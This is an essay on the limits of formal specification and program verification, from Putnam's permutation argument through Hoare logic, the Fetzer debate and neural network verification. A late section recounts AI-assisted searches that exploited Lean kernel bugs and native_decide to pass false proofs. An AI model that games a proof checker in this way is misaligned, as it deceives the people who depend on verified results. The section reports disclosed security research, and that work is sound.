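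Many theories do not achieve even that much. In a first-order language, "for all" and "there exists" range over the objects in the domain but not over sets of those objects. A collection is countable if its members can be arranged in a list, which may be endless. Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem are the source of the following theorem:

If a theory in a countable first-order language has an infinite structure, it has a structure of every infinite size.

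*The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes that no first-order theory rich enough to contain arithmetic fixes an infinite structure up to isomorphism. Such a theory has models of different sizes, and their elements cannot be paired off one to one.

For the downward half of the theorem, suppose the possible distances in a theory of robots are all the non-negative real numbers, which Cantor proved cannot be listed. We start with a few of them. For each relation the language can describe, such as being halfway between two chosen numbers, we add one number that stands in that relation to the chosen ones, if the full structure contains one. We repeat this without end. The language has only countably many formulas, so each round adds at most countably many numbers, and the final collection is countable. Yet every "there exists" sentence that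 was true in the full structure still has a witness in the smaller one, and all sentences of the language keep their truth values.

This is less of a problem for engineers than it sounds, because anything they derive from the theory holds in both the small structure and the large one. A first-order theory can also fix a finite structure up to isomorphism. A second-order language, which adds quantifiers over sets of objects, can do the same for some infinite structures, provided those quantifiers range over every set of objects in the domain. But a theory that fixes its structure up to isomorphism may still not fix what its words refer to, and Hilary Putnam argued from the 1970s onward that it does not.

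### Swapping a person and a mannequin

Putnam's simplest argument keeps the same objects and changes only which words go with which. Suppose the domain contains a person, a mannequin and a crate. The language has names a, b and c, a predicate Person, a predicate Brakes for the things the robot brakes for, and a two-place predicate Nearer for "is nearer to the robot than". A small safety theory contains four sentences:

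1. Person(a)
2. ¬Person(b) and ¬Person(c)
3. ∀x(Person(x) → Brakes(x))
4. Nearer(a, c)

In the warehouse, the person is nearest to the robot, the crate is next, and the mannequin is furthest away. The robot brakes for the person only. Now exchange the person and the mannequin wherever they occur in the interpretation, and leave the crate alone:

| Symbol | Intended interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
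|---|---|---|
| a | the person | the mannequin |
| b | the mannequin | the person |
| c | the crate | the crate |
| Person | the person | the mannequin |
| Brakes | the person | the mannequin |
| Nearer | (person, crate), (crate, mannequin), (person, mannequin) | (mannequin, crate), (crate, person), (mannequin, person) |

Under the swapped interpretation, sentence 1 is true because a stands for the mannequin, which is in the set for Person. Sentence 2 is true because neither the person nor the crate is in that set. Sentence 3 is true because the only thing in the set for Person is also in the set for Brakes. Sentence 4 is true because the pair (mannequin, crate) is on the new list for Nearer. False sentences also stay false. For example, Brakes(b) was false when b stood for the mannequin, and it is still false now that b stands for the person.

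The same holds for every sentence in this language. Its truth depends only on which objects in the domain belong to which sets, and the swap keeps the domain and exchanges the two objects everywhere. Adding axioms therefore does not fix what the terms refer to. Adding a predicate does not help either, because we can swap the two objects in its set too. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, states more generally that, apart from trivial cases, a theory with at least one structure has many different isomorphic structures with the same domain. This result does not depend on first-order logic, so using a second-order language does not avoid it.

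A specification also has to cover runs of the robot that have not happened. Putnam dealt with this by making a swap in each possible situation. Vann McGee replied, as Button reports, that a name such as "Ann" must refer to the same thing in every situation where that thing exists. If Ann is absent from some runs and the mannequin from others, one fixed swap cannot work for all of them. McGee's condition excludes many swapped interpretations, but not when the same three objects are present in every run.

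Timothy Bays objected that Putnam's proofs may use a stronger mathematical theory than his opponents accept. Button, in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, grants this for one of Putnam's arguments but not for the permutation argument, which needs very little mathematics. It requires only that if a theory has a structure, it also has an unintended one, and anyone who believes the theory already accepts that it has a structure.

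Suppose the robot brakes for the mannequin and drives into the person. Under the intended interpretation, sentence 3 is then false. But if Person refers to the mannequin, sentence 3 is true, and we can choose the rest of the interpretation to make the other sentences true as well. If every interpretation that made the theory true counted as correct, this robot would satisfy its specification. Lewis (1984) argues more generally in *Putnam's Paradox* that if words refer to whatever makes our total theory true, then almost any world makes almost any consistent theory true, and we can hardly be wrong about anything. He took this to refute that account of reference and concluded that something besides the truth of our sentences must restrict what our words refer to. The rest of the debate is about what that could be.

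### Causes and natural properties

The most popular candidate for what fixes reference is causation. People learn and use the word "person" because they meet people, not mannequins. Button lists two limits on this idea. First, if numbers have no causal effects, causal links can't rule out a permutation of the numbers. Second, it is hard to state which causal links are the right ones. A camera system that signals "person" at the sight of people and of mannequins in high-visibility vests has causal links to both, so someone must explain why signaling at a mannequin is an error and not part of what the signal means.

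Lewis held that what words refer to depends partly on the things themselves. Most sets of objects are miscellaneous, but a few have members that resemble one another in some objective respect. He argued that the more natural a set or property is in this sense, the better a candidate it is for what a word refers to. His example of a poor candidate is an object composed of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that his account measures naturalness by the length of the shortest definition in perfectly natural terms. On this account, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between using natural properties and making our theory true.

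In the warehouse example, the swapped interpretation gives Nearer a less natural meaning. We can explain the original relation by comparing two distances, but to explain the new one we must add that the person and the mannequin first exchange places. The new meaning of Person, "made of plastic and shaped like a human", is not obviously less natural than "human". Naturalness therefore counts more clearly against the swapped interpretation as a whole than against its reading of Person. Button doubts that the world guarantees a single most natural interpretation of even our best theory. Williams (2005) defends the proposal against the charge that it is ad hoc, but argues that it has severe limitations.

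Putnam had a general answer to all such proposals. He called the claim that causation fixes reference "just more theory", to which the permutation also applies. If we added a predicate Causes to the language, together with the sentence "Person refers only to things that cause uses of the word", the permutation would assign new relations to Causes and "refers". The added sentence would remain true while Person still picked out the mannequin.

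Lewis replied that an interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, rather than make a description of the constraint true. Suppose someone ties a label reading "person" to Ann's jacket and writes in a notebook that the label is tied to Ann. Putnam can reinterpret the sentence in the notebook, but the label stays tied where it was. Likewise, if causation does fix reference, it does so whether or not anyone has written a theory of it.

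Lewis admitted that he could not win the dispute under the usual rules of debate. Whatever constraint he described, a challenger could ask how the words of the description got their reference, and ask again after each reply. He thought that these rules favour sceptics and that the description might still be correct. He agreed with Putnam that if we fixed reference purely by deciding how our words are to refer, the decision would be another sentence open to reinterpretation. Lewis concluded that reference depends partly on facts that we do not stipulate. His position seems the stronger one, although it leaves open which facts those are.

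### Engineers who can point at things

The permutation argument shows that no set of formal sentences, however long, distinguishes people from mannequins by itself, so adding axioms cannot remove the need for an outside interpretation. An engineer who receives only the specification and its proof cannot tell from them what the terms refer to.

It does not follow that engineers fail to refer to people, and Putnam did not believe that they do. PhilPapers' overview *The model theoretic argument* explains that he treated radical indeterminacy as an absurd consequence and used it against metaphysical realism, the view that the world is as it is independently of how we think about it and that our words correspond to it. An engineer can point to Ann and say, "This is a person, and that thing over there is not," which settles two cases without relying on the formal language. A sceptic could reinterpret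 the engineer's gesture too, but the same scepticism would apply to fire regulations and accident reports, so it gives no special reason to distrust specifications written in symbols.

Pointing leaves smaller questions open. Engineers who agree about Ann in the aisle may disagree about a driver inside a forklift cab, or about a hand that reaches through a shelf. Lewis calls this moderate indeterminacy, because the rival interpretations have much in common, and he accepts that it exists. More sentences can help here because they can use words that already refer to something. In Lewis's example, a detective introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The description can fix who the name refers to because "murder" already has a reference. In the same way, "d is the distance from the robot's casing to the nearest part of any human body" makes the requirement more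 precise for readers who know what casings and bodies are.

The engineer's gesture does not affect the robot's software, which computes "person" from camera images. If the software responds to the mannequin and misses Ann when she crouches, the proof will still pass the checker. The engineers can find the fault by placing Ann and then the mannequin in front of the camera. Because this test involves Ann herself, reinterpreting her name cannot change the result.

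## From a proved program to a running machine

Placing Ann in front of the camera tests how the robot's software responds to people, but it doesn't establish that the robot's computer carries out the program the engineers proved correct. A program is a text, while a processor is silicon in which voltages change. Since the 1970s, computer scientists and philosophers have argued about whether a proof about the text can guarantee anything about the silicon.

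### Hoare triples

In 1969 the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, building on work by Robert Floyd, published axioms and rules for reasoning about programs. The basic statement of his logic, in today's notation, is a triple:

{P} C {Q}

C is a piece of code, and P and Q are formulas about its variables. The triple means that if P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards.

Suppose the robot's software keeps the distance to the nearest person, in whole centimetres, in a variable called gap, and the speed it commands in a variable called speed. One line of the program sets the speed, with := meaning "takes the value":

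if gap < 50 then speed := 0 else speed := 30

We want to prove that after this line the software commands movement only if gap is at least 50. Let Q be the formula "speed > 0 → gap ≥ 50". Hoare's rule for assignments is that Q is true after x := E if Q with E in place of x is true beforehand. His rule for "if B then C₁ else C₂" lets us prove Q by proving it after C₁ assuming B is true beforehand, and after C₂ assuming B is false beforehand.

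1. Writing 0 for speed in Q gives "0 > 0 → gap ≥ 50". This is true because 0 > 0 is false, so {gap < 50} speed := 0 {Q}.
2. Writing 30 for speed gives "30 > 0 → gap ≥ 50". This is true whenever gap ≥ 50, so {gap ≥ 50} speed := 30 {Q}.
3. Since gap ≥ 50 is the negation of gap < 50, the rule for "if" gives {true} if gap < 50 then speed := 0 else speed := 30 {Q}.

The precondition "true" means that the result holds whatever values the variables have at the start.

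Proving a loop correct requires an invariant, a formula that stays true on every pass. If the software finds the smallest of n sensor readings by examining them one at a time, a suitable invariant is "gap is no larger than any reading examined so far". It is true after the first reading, and each pass preserves it, so it is still true when the loop has examined all n readings, whatever the value of n. This argument doesn't show that the loop ends. A program that runs forever satisfies every triple, so programmers prove termination separately.

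The assignment rule also contains an assumption about the machine. For every whole number N, it gives {x = N} x := x + 24 {x = N + 24}. But a processor that stores x in 64 bits cannot store numbers of 2⁶⁴ or more. If N is just below that limit, the sum wraps around to a small number, just as 3 + 1 = 0 in arithmetic modulo 4. Hoare showed how to write axioms for such limits, but someone still has to find out which axioms fit the processor.

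Hoare called programming an exact science, in which people could in principle deduce from a program's text alone everything that follows from running it "in any given environment". The University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* reproduces another passage, in which he looked forward to proofs about the program, the hardware and the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the processor. People could then predict the program's results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

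### Proof as a social process

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that verification would never do for programming what proof does for mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read the proof, criticise it and use the result. Even then, "only a tiny fraction" of published theorems come to be understood and believed by any sizable group (quoted in Koenig, 2014, *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*). Proofs about programs are so long, boring and numerous that hardly anyone would read them.

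John McCarthy, a pioneer of the field, answered the point about boredom in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989). He wrote that people expected from the beginning that these proofs would be too long and dull to check by hand, and meant computers to check them. That leaves less for human readers to do, but they still have to read the specification and trust the checker. Leslie Lamport, who replied to the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, later credited it with excellent observations. But he thought it compared a reasonable engineering approach that ignored verification with the unrealistic hopes of verification's most naive supporters. He conceded that there were quite a few such supporters.

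De Millo and his colleagues also pointed out that programs lack continuity. Abramson and Pike, in *When Formal Systems Kill* (2011), explain this by comparison with an aircraft wing, which an engineer can build to carry one and a half times the expected load. Programmers have no such safety factor, because changing a single 1 to a 0 can reverse what a program does. This makes proofs harder, but it also weakens testing. Lawrence Paulson, in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), imagines a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, a fault that no ordinary test drive would reveal.

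### Models and causes

Brian Cantwell Smith's *Limits of Correctness in Computers* (1985) opens with a false alarm in 1960, when an American early-warning system in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. Smith argued that every program deals with the world through a model, a simplified description that leaves some things out. A correctness proof compares the program with a specification written in terms of the same model. The proof shows that the program and specification are consistent, but it does not test how well the model fits the world, so a warning program could be proved correct even if its model omitted the moon.

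Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer went further. In the abstract of *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he argued that deduction can verify algorithms, which are logical structures, but not programs, which are "causal models of those structures". He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

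The article provoked a flood of letters. Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), reports that some writers accused Fetzer of knowing nothing about the subject and others attacked the editor for publishing him. The more thoughtful letters included one by William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, who summarised his argument in a form that he largely accepted. With Fetzer's own short statement added, it runs as follows:

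1. People verify a program in order to guarantee how it will perform.
2. A program performs only when a physical machine runs it, so its performance is the behaviour of a complex causal system.
3. We can know how a causal system will behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.
4. Therefore no mathematical proof can guarantee how a program will perform.
5. Therefore people have little to gain and much to lose by seeking such guarantees.

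People already disagreed in 1989 about whether verifiers seek a guarantee. Bevier, Smith and Young replied that they wanted highly accurate predictions and regarded verification as a physical science. Paulson, who signed one of the 1989 letters, now holds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets us stop testing altogether. But McCarthy said the goal of verification was to eliminate testing a program on cases, so Fetzer was attacking a real position. McCarthy didn't expect certainty either. He listed five things that could still go wrong with a verified program: the machine may fail, its manual may describe it incorrectly, the compiler or the proof checker may contain errors, and the specification may not describe what the customer wanted.

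Running programs are clearly physical, but Barwise found that the word "program" is ambiguous. It can mean the copy in a robot's memory, which is physical and has effects, or the text that many copies share, which is abstract. Correctness proofs are about the text, though they can also use a mathematical model of how the copy acts on the machine. Bevier and his colleagues compared a physical logic gate with the mathematical function it computes. The two don't always agree, but anyone who denies that they are usefully related has to reject physical science too.

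Deduction is useful for physical systems even though experience never gives certainty. Abramson and Pike describe aircraft computers that engineers prove correct on the assumption that no more than a certain number of parts fail. Suppose three computers vote on every command, a proof shows that the command is right if at most one of them fails, and each fails in a given hour with probability 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two or more computers fail in the same hour with a probability of about 3 in a million. As long as the proof's other assumptions hold, a wrong command is no more likely than that. Engineers need evidence from real computers to support the failure rate and the independence of the failures, and the proof lets them use that evidence to bound the probability of a wrong command.

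In *Fetzer*, Peter Ladkin (2019) gives a counterexample to the conclusion that such proofs are impossible. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", such as "At every moment the robot is either moving or not moving", a single step of logic proves that a real program running on real hardware satisfies it. This refutes Fetzer's claim as he worded it, but he could reply by restricting the claim to specifications that a machine could violate, since a requirement that nothing could violate protects nobody.

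None of this implies that people should stop seeking guarantees. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the journal's editor asked to put the dispute into perspective, held that a proof shows only that certain kinds of errors are impossible. That is less than a guarantee of performance, but still worth the effort. Fetzer's reasoning would also count against calculating the strength of a bridge, since a bridge is a causal system too.

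Barwise traced much of the quarrel to the Fallacy of Identification, his name for failing to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models. His reply to a mathematician, Richard Dudley, gives an example. Dudley had complained that Barwise quoted Hoare's remark about exact science without the words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that "environment" has two meanings in computer science. If Hoare meant the physical surroundings of a computer, then Fetzer was right and the deduction is impossible. If he meant a mathematical description of them, the deduction is possible, but it is only as useful as the description is accurate. Barwise's diagnosis seems correct. It leaves Fetzer with a sound point about certainty, but that point applies to all applied mathematics and is no special objection to proofs about programs.

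### When a device implements a program

Barwise holds that a model fits a machine only if some mapping from the model's crucial features to features of the machine preserves their structure, at least in normal circumstances. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that such mappings are far too easy to find. He claimed that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state comes next. Putnam was arguing against the theory that having a mind consists in implementing the right program.

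A crate that stands in the warehouse for four seconds can be mapped onto an automaton that alternates between two states, STOP and GO. The crate's molecules keep moving, so its physical condition is slightly different each second. If we call the four conditions c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄, and define STOP as "c₁ or c₃" and GO as "c₂ or c₄", the crate passes through STOP, GO, STOP and GO, as the automaton's rule requires. With other groupings, the same four seconds would implement other automata. If this counts as implementation, we learn almost nothing about a chip from being told that it runs the verified program.

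David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's mapping covers only what actually happened. If a forklift had nudged the crate after one second, the crate would have entered some condition on neither list. Chalmers required that any condition the mapping counts as STOP would lead to one it counts as GO, even in runs that never take place. If the automaton takes inputs, every possible input must produce the right transition. The robot's processor can meet this standard. When gap is 200 and the software commands a speed of 30, the processor would have stored 0 in speed if gap had been 40.

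Chalmers found that this was still too weak. An object that contains a reliable clock and a dial with many settings satisfies it for every automaton without inputs, because the clock always moves to a new reading and someone can group the readings to suit any rule. He therefore also required the mapping to match each variable in the program's state to a separate part of the device, and required these parts to affect one another as the program describes. A crate with a clock inside has no part that plays the role of the variable gap and affects another part that plays the role of the variable speed.

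Under these conditions, "this chip runs that program" is a substantial claim about causes, and much of it concerns situations that never arise. Engineers can test only a sample of these situations and must rely on physics for the rest, which they are in a fairly good position to do. Abramson and Pike adopt the philosopher John Haugeland's description of computers as automatic formal systems, physical devices that manipulate symbols by formal rules with exact, repeatable results. The results repeat because a circuit treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, so small disturbances don't change the results. Barwise accordingly judged the mathematical models of computers to be better than most models in applied mathematics. However, Chalmers's conditions connect the variable gap only to memory cells, not to a distance in the aisle.

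### Faults outside the proofs

The trusted base of a verified system consists of the hardware, tools and assumptions that must be right for the result to hold in practice. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs from interfering with one another. In 2009 its developers announced a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code satisfy a formal specification. The trusted base they published included the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the machine and about 600 lines of assembly code. Later work compared the compiled instructions for some processors with the C code, which removed the compiler from the trusted base in those versions.

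Gerwin Klein, one of the leaders of the seL4 team, told Paulson that the team still tests code that the proof assumes is correct and configurations that nobody has verified. It also tests how fast verified code runs and whether the kernel's interface is the one people intended.

CompCert, a compiler for C, comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the meaning of a program. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published tests of CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. In CompCert they found errors in the front end, which reads the program text and which the proof did not then cover. They also found that its formal description of a processor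 omitted the 16-bit limit on one instruction field, so CompCert produced instructions with numbers too large for the field, and another tool rejected them. After the developers made repairs, the team tested CompCert for about six years of processor time without finding a case in which it silently produced wrong code, though they found such cases in every other compiler they tested.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which coordinate several computers through messages. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols, the verified rules for exchanging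 messages.

These studies support both verification and Fetzer's warning. Proofs seem to have kept errors out of the parts they covered, and the remaining errors were mostly in places where people had made assumptions about the surrounding software or hardware. The numbers don't measure how common such errors are, because the researchers deliberately searched for them in a handful of systems.

### A bug in a program proved correct in Lean

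Lean is a language for writing programs and proofs. In 2026 a group of AI agents used it to write and verify lean-zip, a version of the data-compression library zlib. lean-zip's main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, presents this theorem as machine-checked correctness at every compression level. A program that just copied its input would satisfy the theorem too, but lean-zip also includes proofs about the compression method itself.

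Kiran Gopinathan tried to break lean-zip and described the result that April in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He removed the theorems and documentation from a copy of the code so that Claude, the AI agent he used, would not know it had been verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed other programs huge numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, they found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but they led to two bugs.

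One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that provides memory and file access to every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. A 156-byte ZIP file can list its content size as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The sum is then 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and may then write far more. An attacker can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program. The fault was in the trusted base, since every proof about how a Lean program runs assumes that the runtime works. The same kind of wrap-around makes Hoare's triple for x := x + 24 false on a real processor.

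The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. It accepted the size claimed in the file without checking it, tried to allocate several exabytes of memory, and crashed. No theorem covered this part, so the specification was incomplete if it was meant to cover archives. The proofs were not at fault in either case. Gopinathan calls the clean record of the verified code the remarkable result, but the theorems don't fully explain it, because Lean's type system prevents many memory faults even in unverified programs.

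### Errors in the proof checker

McCarthy considered it unlikely that a proof checker's bugs would happen to make it wrongly confirm its own correctness. That is reasonable if bugs occur by chance, but less so when people or AI systems search for proofs that exploit them. Patrick Hulin, with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every Lean proof. Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July 2026 (Lean 2026). Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd.

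The kernel accepted the disproof because of another bug. Gopinathan reduced it on 28 July to a short proof of "False", from which every statement follows, and the developers released a repair within an hour of his report, according to their account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Users have found errors of this kind in many other proof assistants, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* Mathematicians can guard against such errors by using a second, independently written checker. The Lean release notes explain that one such checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had an unrelated one, and that Kumar showed a single proof could exploit both. A second checker therefore protects well against accidental errors, but less well against a proof designed to exploit bugs in both checkers.

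In September 2026 a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem passed Lean's checks, although Lean's kernel contained no error. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by Trail of Bits, the security firm that produced the proof, describes a function that cuts a piece out of a text. Under the function's logical definition, a piece taken from an astronomically distant position is empty, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean's native_decide command lets users settle a calculation by running compiled code, and it adds the result to the proof as an axiom. The firm proved from the definition that the piece was empty, used native_decide to "prove" that it was not, and derived Fermat's theorem from the contradiction.

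Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, and the list for this proof included the one that native_decide had added. The only reason to accept that axiom was what a physical computer did when it ran the compiled code, so this formal proof took an observation of a machine as an axiom.

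## Properties stated only over a system's inputs and outputs

The wrap-around in Lean's runtime could make a program write beyond the memory it had reserved. That is a fault whether the bytes encode holiday photos or the settings of a power station, so a requirement that forbids it doesn't have to mention what they encode. Requirements like this are the best evidence that safety specifications can be free of real-world content, because they constrain what a program does with its inputs, memory and outputs regardless of what those represent. Researchers have extended the approach to neural networks, which they treat as functions from lists of numbers to lists of numbers.

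### Memory safety and non-interference

A program is memory-safe if it uses only memory that it has reserved. For every address a:

G(access(a) → reserved(a))

Here access(a) is true when the program reads or writes at a, and reserved(a) is true while the program holds that address. Stricter versions also require each access to stay inside the right block of memory, so that a program can't read past the end of a ten-cell list into another list.

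Non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, means that secret inputs make no difference to public outputs. Let P(h, l) be the public output of a program with secret input h and public input l. The requirement is:

∀h ∀h′ ∀l  P(h, l) = P(h′, l)

Suppose the warehouse's software reads a code from a worker's medical record as h and a shelf number as l. A program that displays l + h violates the requirement, because for shelf 5 it displays 5 if the code is 0 and 6 if the code is 1. A program that displays l + h − h also reads the record, but it satisfies the requirement because it always displays l. A violation is a difference between two runs, so we can't find one by watching a single run. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow them in safety specifications.

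Both formulas are true or false of a program as a mathematical object, and neither refers to anything outside the computer. A proof of either holds wherever the program is used, provided the machine runs it correctly. The formulas are therefore counterexamples to the claim that every specification describes the physical world.

Deciding what counts as secret and what counts as output requires knowledge of the world. A program that counts up to the secret h and then always displays "done" satisfies the formula if the output is just the displayed word, but an onlooker with a stopwatch can estimate h. The engineer can add running time to the output, but then has to decide whether to add power consumption too. Non-interference protects a secret only if the engineer's list of outputs includes everything that an attacker can observe. A login program can't satisfy the formula, because its response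 to a guess depends on the stored password, so its designers must decide how much it may reveal.

### Outputs and outcomes

An input-output property relates what goes into a system to what comes out. If f is the system, it has the form:

∀x R(x, f(x))

An input-outcome property concerns what happens next. Let c(s) be what the sensors report in situation s, and let W(s, y) be the situation that results if the system outputs y in s. The property then has the form:

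∀s Safe(W(s, f(c(s))))

"The code commands a speed of 0 whenever the variable `gap` is below 50" is an input-output property, while "the robot never hits anyone" is an input-outcome property. Neither implies the other. If someone steps out from behind a shelf faster than the robot can brake, the robot can hit them even though the code satisfies the first property. If the code is wrong but the motor is unplugged, the robot satisfies the second property without satisfying the first.

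Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, which supplies W, we can verify only input-output properties. These are enough for a sorting program, because the sorted list is the outcome people want. They are also enough for some security requirements, and Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models includes a level for guarantees that hold in all possible worlds and so need no W. They are not enough for a robot, because its outputs are motor commands and people care about what the motors do.

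### Local robustness

Nobody can write down a formula for which photographs show a person. Researchers therefore often verify something easier, which is that small changes to a photograph don't change the label a network gives it. A network f is locally robust at an input x, for a chosen size ε, if:

∀x′ (‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε → f(x′) = f(x))

The bars stand for a distance between two lists of numbers, usually the largest change in any single number. If the numbers are pixel values, every pixel may change by up to ε.

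For example, a classifier could take the brightness of two pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1, compute the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.2, and output "person" if the score is positive. For the image x = (0.6, 0.7), the score is 1.8 + 2.8 − 3.2 = 1.4, so the label is "person". If each pixel changes by at most ε, the score falls by at most 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. It stays positive if 7ε < 1.4, so the label is the same for all of the infinitely many images whose pixels each differ from those of x by less than 0.2. At ε = 0.2, the image (0.4, 0.5) has a score of exactly 0, and the label changes.

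With ordinary straight-line distance, the score falls fastest in the direction of the weight vector (3, 4), which has length 5, so it falls by at most 5ε and the classifier is robust for ε < 0.28. For ε = 0.25, the classifier is therefore robust under straight-line distance but not under the other distance. We can't choose between the two by mathematics alone. We would need to know how images in the warehouse vary, for example whether dim light darkens all pixels together or dirt on the lens blacks out a few.

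Local robustness also doesn't require the label to be correct. A classifier that outputs "person" for every image is robust for every ε. Only constant classifiers like this one can be robust at every image. A photograph of a person can be changed into one of an empty aisle through a series of steps smaller than ε, and if the label stays the same at every step, the empty aisle is also labeled "person". A robustness specification therefore has to be limited to particular images, which people usually take from a collection of photographs.

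In practice ε often reflects what verifiers can handle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems in an annual contest between verification programs. One set concerns indoor robots whose cameras move by distances such as 0.01 mm. Another concerns networks that predict settings for power grids. The designers of the power-grid set adjusted the size of the input changes according to whether a simple attack could easily find a violation, and they concede that the changes do not exactly match physical laws.

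Training for a larger ε lowers both accuracy and the share of images for which robustness can be proved. In a third set, a network trained on small colour images for ε = 2/255, or two steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale, labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove 66.0% both correct and robust. For a network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255, which is still a small change in brightness, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. In *Science of Safe AI*, a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) criticise "narrow and artificial threat models" of this kind and note that real images change because of rain, fog or alterations that people make to a scene. A robustness proof is still useful against an attacker who can alter pixels only slightly, but it provides little assurance against changes such as fog.

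### Turn advisories for aircraft

The best-known specifications for neural networks use numbers that have a physical meaning. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and researchers built an experimental version of it from 45 small neural networks. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe an encounter between two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

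In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties of these networks together with Reluplex, an early verifier. Some forbid the advisory "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead, some require it when the other aircraft is far away, and others require or forbid particular turns. Property 3 applies when all of these conditions hold:

| Condition | What the number stands for |
|---|---|
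| 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 | distance to the other aircraft, in feet |
| −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 | direction of the other aircraft, in radians from straight ahead |
| ψ ≥ 3.10 | heading of the other aircraft relative to one's own, in radians (π would be exactly opposite) |
| v_own ≥ 980 | one's own speed, in feet per second |
| v_int ≥ 960 | speed of the other aircraft, in feet per second |

The property requires that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score, so the system must advise some turn. The formula concerns only five input numbers and five output numbers. The right-hand column, which a verifier doesn't use, makes it a requirement about aircraft.

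Even with the units, the property does not specify whether the aircraft collide. They approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they would meet in less than a second. A turn in either direction satisfies property 3, even one that is too late or in the wrong direction. Whether the advice helps depends on how quickly the aircraft turns and what the other one does, which is the information in W.

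### What network verifiers can prove

Most leading verifiers extend the calculation for the two-pixel classifier. They compute bounds on the values each layer of a network can take, and use these to bound the values of the next layer. If the final bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, they split the problem into smaller cases and compute bounds for each.

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winning program in the 2026 competition, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. Three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with 139 proofs and 47 violations, in under two minutes each. In 2017, attempts to settle some of these problems took days or never finished. Image problems remain harder, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 robustness problems that the set's designer selected to span a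 range of difficulty.

The largest network in the 2025 neural network verification competition had 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It was also the largest a year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Large language models have billions or more.

A verifier's answer is also weaker evidence than a proof that a separate program has checked. The competition doesn't yet require verifiers to output such proofs, though the organisers name this as a longer-term goal. They recorded 94 answers from one of the top four programs, and one from the winner, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also analyse networks in exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers when running them, so an input very close to a boundary may violate a property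 on one computer and satisfy it on another.

### The embedding gap

Networks learn best from numbers of similar size, so other code rescales each input before it reaches the ACAS Xu networks. This code subtracts 650 from the aircraft's own speed and divides the result by 1,100, which turns the speed limit of 980 into 0.3. For the other aircraft, it subtracts 600 and divides by 1,200, which turns the limit of 960 into 0.3 as well. Both limits therefore appear as 0.3 in the file that the verifier reads.

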